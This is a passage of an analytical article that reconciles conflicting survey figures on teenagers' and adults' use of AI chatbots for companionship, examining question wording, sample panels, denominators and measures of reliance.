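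Role-play and flirting could account for some of the remainder, if teenagers counted them as social purposes in one survey and as entertainment in the other. The samples may also have contributed. NORC, the research organization that ran the Common Sense Media survey, interviewed 719 teenagers from a probability-based panel and 341 from an opt-in panel, according to eMarketer. Ignoring weighting, if 28 percent of the first group used companions socially, 44 percent of the opt-in group would have needed to for the total to reach 33 percent, which is possible. If only 16 percent of the first group did, the opt-in figure would have needed to be 69 percent, which is hard to believe. So wording explains most of the original gap, and the opt-in panel could explain at most a small part.

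### A gap that wording does not explain

The Pew and Digital Wellness Lab surveys are harder to reconcile, even though they took place only five weeks apart. In the lab's survey, 30 percent of American respondents said they socialized with chatbots "often" or "almost always", while 16 percent of Pew's respondents said they had ever had a casual conversation with one. The lab's figure should be the lower of the two, because it leaves out people who socialized with chatbots only occasionally.

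Part of the gap exists because the lab surveyed only teenagers who had used a chatbot. If 64 percent of American teenagers use chatbots, as Pew found, the lab's 30 percent is about 19 percent of all teenagers. This adjustment removes most of the difference, but the share who frequently socialize with chatbots is still larger than the share who had ever chatted casually with one.

The lab's respondents don't seem to have been unusually heavy chatbot users. Thirty-six percent of the Americans among them used chatbots daily. In Pew's survey, about three in ten teenagers did, or nearly half of the teenagers who used chatbots at all.

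The word "often" may have caused some of the trouble. A girl who opens a chatbot twice a month, both times for company, could reasonably answer "almost always" when a survey asks how often she uses chatbots to socialize. She would be describing how much of her chatbot use is social, not how much time she spends socializing with chatbots.

The opt-in panel is another possible cause. The lab removed people who failed attention checks or answered suspiciously fast, but these checks don't catch someone who reads every question and tends to pick the positive answers. Among the lab's American respondents, 46 percent of daily users and 18 percent of less frequent users agreed that they thought of their chatbot as a real person, or about 29 percent of recent users overall. Some teenagers surely do feel this way, but the share seems high enough to suggest that a fair number were agreeing with statements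 regardless of what they said.

### Percentages of different groups

The share also depends on which group it is measured against. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 86 percent of children used AI, and 37 percent of those users had used it to discuss feelings or personal problems. Those same children make up about 32 percent of all children. If they all did so with chatbots, which 67 percent of children had used, they also make up about 47 percent of chatbot users.

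Common Sense Media's survey defined "AI users" unusually broadly, because it counted the AI summaries above search results as AI use. The Digital Wellness Lab excluded them. A child who had only read such summaries would lower the companionship rate among AI users in Common Sense Media's survey and would not be eligible for the Digital Wellness Lab's.

The Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51 percent of American adults used AI chatbots in June 2026. If Elon is right that 27 percent of adults are AI companion users by its definition, they make up roughly half of adult chatbot users.

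### Why several thirds are not a confirmation

Several surveys report a share of about one third, but for different measures. One third of Gallup's respondents had used AI for companionship, and the same share of young people in Young Life's study had an AI companion. One third of American teenagers used AI companions for social purposes in 2025, and about a third of all children in Common Sense Media's 2026 survey had discussed feelings or problems with AI. In the Elon survey, 31 percent of AI companion users considered their chatbot a friend, but those who did made up only about 8 percent of adult internet users.

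Two surveys confirm each other when they ask similar people the same question and get the same answer. If the questions differ, the answers should usually differ too, so a match can be a reason for doubt. In any one population, fewer people should have an AI companion than have ever used AI for companionship, because the second group also includes people who tried it once and stopped.

The survey by Robb and Mann gives a rough idea of how many people who have tried AI companions use them regularly. In that survey, 72 percent of respondents had ever used one and 52 percent did so at least a few times a month, so about seven in ten of those who had tried one were regular users. If the same proportion held for Gallup's respondents, 33 percent having ever used AI for companionship would mean that about 24 percent did so regularly. For a third to do so regularly, about 46 percent would need to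 have tried it.

Gallup's 33 percent and Young Life's "more than a third" could therefore both be accurate, but only if the surveys differed in some other way, such as the countries, the ages, the panels or what respondents understood by "have".

A figure of "a third" is also easy to find, because a long survey report contains hundreds of percentages and "a third" in a headline can mean anything from about 30 to 36 percent. The Digital Wellness Lab's report alone has American figures of 30 percent for socializing, 31 percent for expressing feelings and 31 percent for role-playing.

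### Why the results do not form a trend

The surveys ran from April 2025 to the summer of 2026, but their figures don't show whether AI companionship rose or fell over that time, because Gallup's question differed from both Pew's and Common Sense Media's. Gallup's 33 percent is almost three times the 12 percent Pew found less than a year earlier, but less than half the 72 percent in Common Sense Media's earlier survey.

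Christian Today's article on the Young Life study is titled *Third of young people now turning to AI for friendship, research finds*. The word "now" implies that fewer did so before, which only an earlier survey with the same question could show.

Small changes in a question's wording can make survey results hard to compare over time. Since February 2026 the Pew Research Center has asked adults whether they "ever use" a chatbot, but in 2024 it asked whether they had "ever used" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and disliked it would answer no to the current question and yes to the old one. Pew lists the two sets of answers separately. With the wording unchanged, the share answering yes rose from 49 percent in February 2026 to 51 percent in June. Each survey had about 3,500 respondents, so the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.5 points, and the rise could be chance.

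Comparable figures for young people may come later. Common Sense Media describes its 2026 survey as the first in a series and plans to put its questions to new groups of children in later years. If 37 percent of AI users discuss their feelings with AI in 2026 and 45 percent do so in 2028, that would be good evidence of a rise in this group. The evidence would be stronger if the share of all children who do so also rose, because the mix of AI users will change.

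### Patterns that recur

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab report different percentages, but both found more companionship use among daily AI users, and the pattern was stronger in the Lab's survey. In its United States sample, 49 percent of daily users and 17 percent of less frequent users agreed that they had developed a close relationship with their chatbot. In Brazil, the figures were 53 and 26 percent.

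The lab's survey also has figures by gender, which Gallup's press coverage lacks. Among American chatbot users, 39 percent of boys and 24 percent of girls frequently used chatbots to socialize. More boys than girls also thought a chatbot could serve as a friend (46 versus 33 percent). The researchers found almost no significant gender differences in Brazil or France, so this may be mostly an American pattern. The gap was smaller among American adults in the Elon survey, where 30 percent of men and 24 percent of women were AI companion users. Among people aged 18 to 29, who overlap with Gallup's age group, the rate was 36 percent.

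Differences in daily use between countries did not reliably predict differences in companionship. Forty-six percent of the lab's Brazilian respondents used chatbots daily, compared with 36 percent of Americans, but the shares who frequently socialized with them were only 4 points apart, a gap that could be due to chance. Both shares were much lower in France, where 20 percent used chatbots daily and 13 percent frequently socialized with them. If Gallup's respondents resemble these younger teenagers, Brazil's lead in daily AI use may come mostly from homework.

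Common Sense Media's 2026 survey also found a link with loneliness. Among children who used AI, 45 percent of those who felt lonely sometimes or often had discussed feelings or problems with it, compared with 31 percent of those who hardly ever or never felt lonely. Neither this survey nor Gallup's could establish whether loneliness or AI use came first.

### Which survey comes closest to measuring reliance

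The Elon survey comes closest, because it asked companion users whether they preferred AI to people and what they would miss without it. These questions distinguish between people who are all counted in the 27 percent. One respondent described AI as a tool and wrote that "the idea of it being anything personal is abhorrent to me". Another, isolated by poor health, wrote, "I do rely on AI to fulfill my social needs."

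When asked whom they would rather talk to, 59 percent of the companion users chose friends and family, 11 percent chose AI, and 27 percent valued both similarly. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24 percent said they would miss it a lot, 40 percent a bit, and 36 percent not at all.

| Answer | Share of AI companion users | Share of adult internet users |
|---|---|---|
| Would miss talking to AI about personal matters a lot | 24 percent | About 6 percent |
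| Find AI more reliable than friends or family at times | 20 percent | About 5 percent |
| Would rather have a conversation with AI | 11 percent | About 3 percent |

If companion users aged 18 to 29 answered like other companion users, about 9 percent of internet users that age would miss AI a lot and 4 percent would rather talk to it. These estimates are rough, because young adults may well differ from 50-year-olds. The survey also did not measure how often people turn to AI for company. It found that 36 percent of companion users used chatbots daily, but that figure includes use for any purpose.

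For children, the nearest equivalent is a question in Common Sense Media's 2026 survey about how hard it would be to give up AI for a month. Twenty percent of AI users, and 42 percent of daily users, said it would be very or somewhat hard. The question covers reliance on AI in general, so the results don't separate children who rely on it for schoolwork from those who confide in it. The survey also found that a quarter of the children who discussed feelings or problems with AI, or about 8 percent of all children, sometimes felt it understood them better than most people.

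In Young Life's study, most respondents who had an AI companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives, Crossmap News reported. This is a weak comparison, because many teenagers have at least one relative they wouldn't confide in.

People can find AI easier to talk to without preferring it, and finding it easier is also much more common. In the Digital Wellness Lab's survey, 65 percent of daily users in the United States and 36 percent of less frequent users found their chatbot easier or more comfortable to interact with than a real person.

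The lab's questionnaire has the best questions about reliance among teenagers. Bickham and colleagues asked how often respondents chatted with AI companions (from never to several times a day), whether they preferred AI companions to real people, and whether they felt out of touch after a while without one. The lab's May 2026 report does not include the answers.
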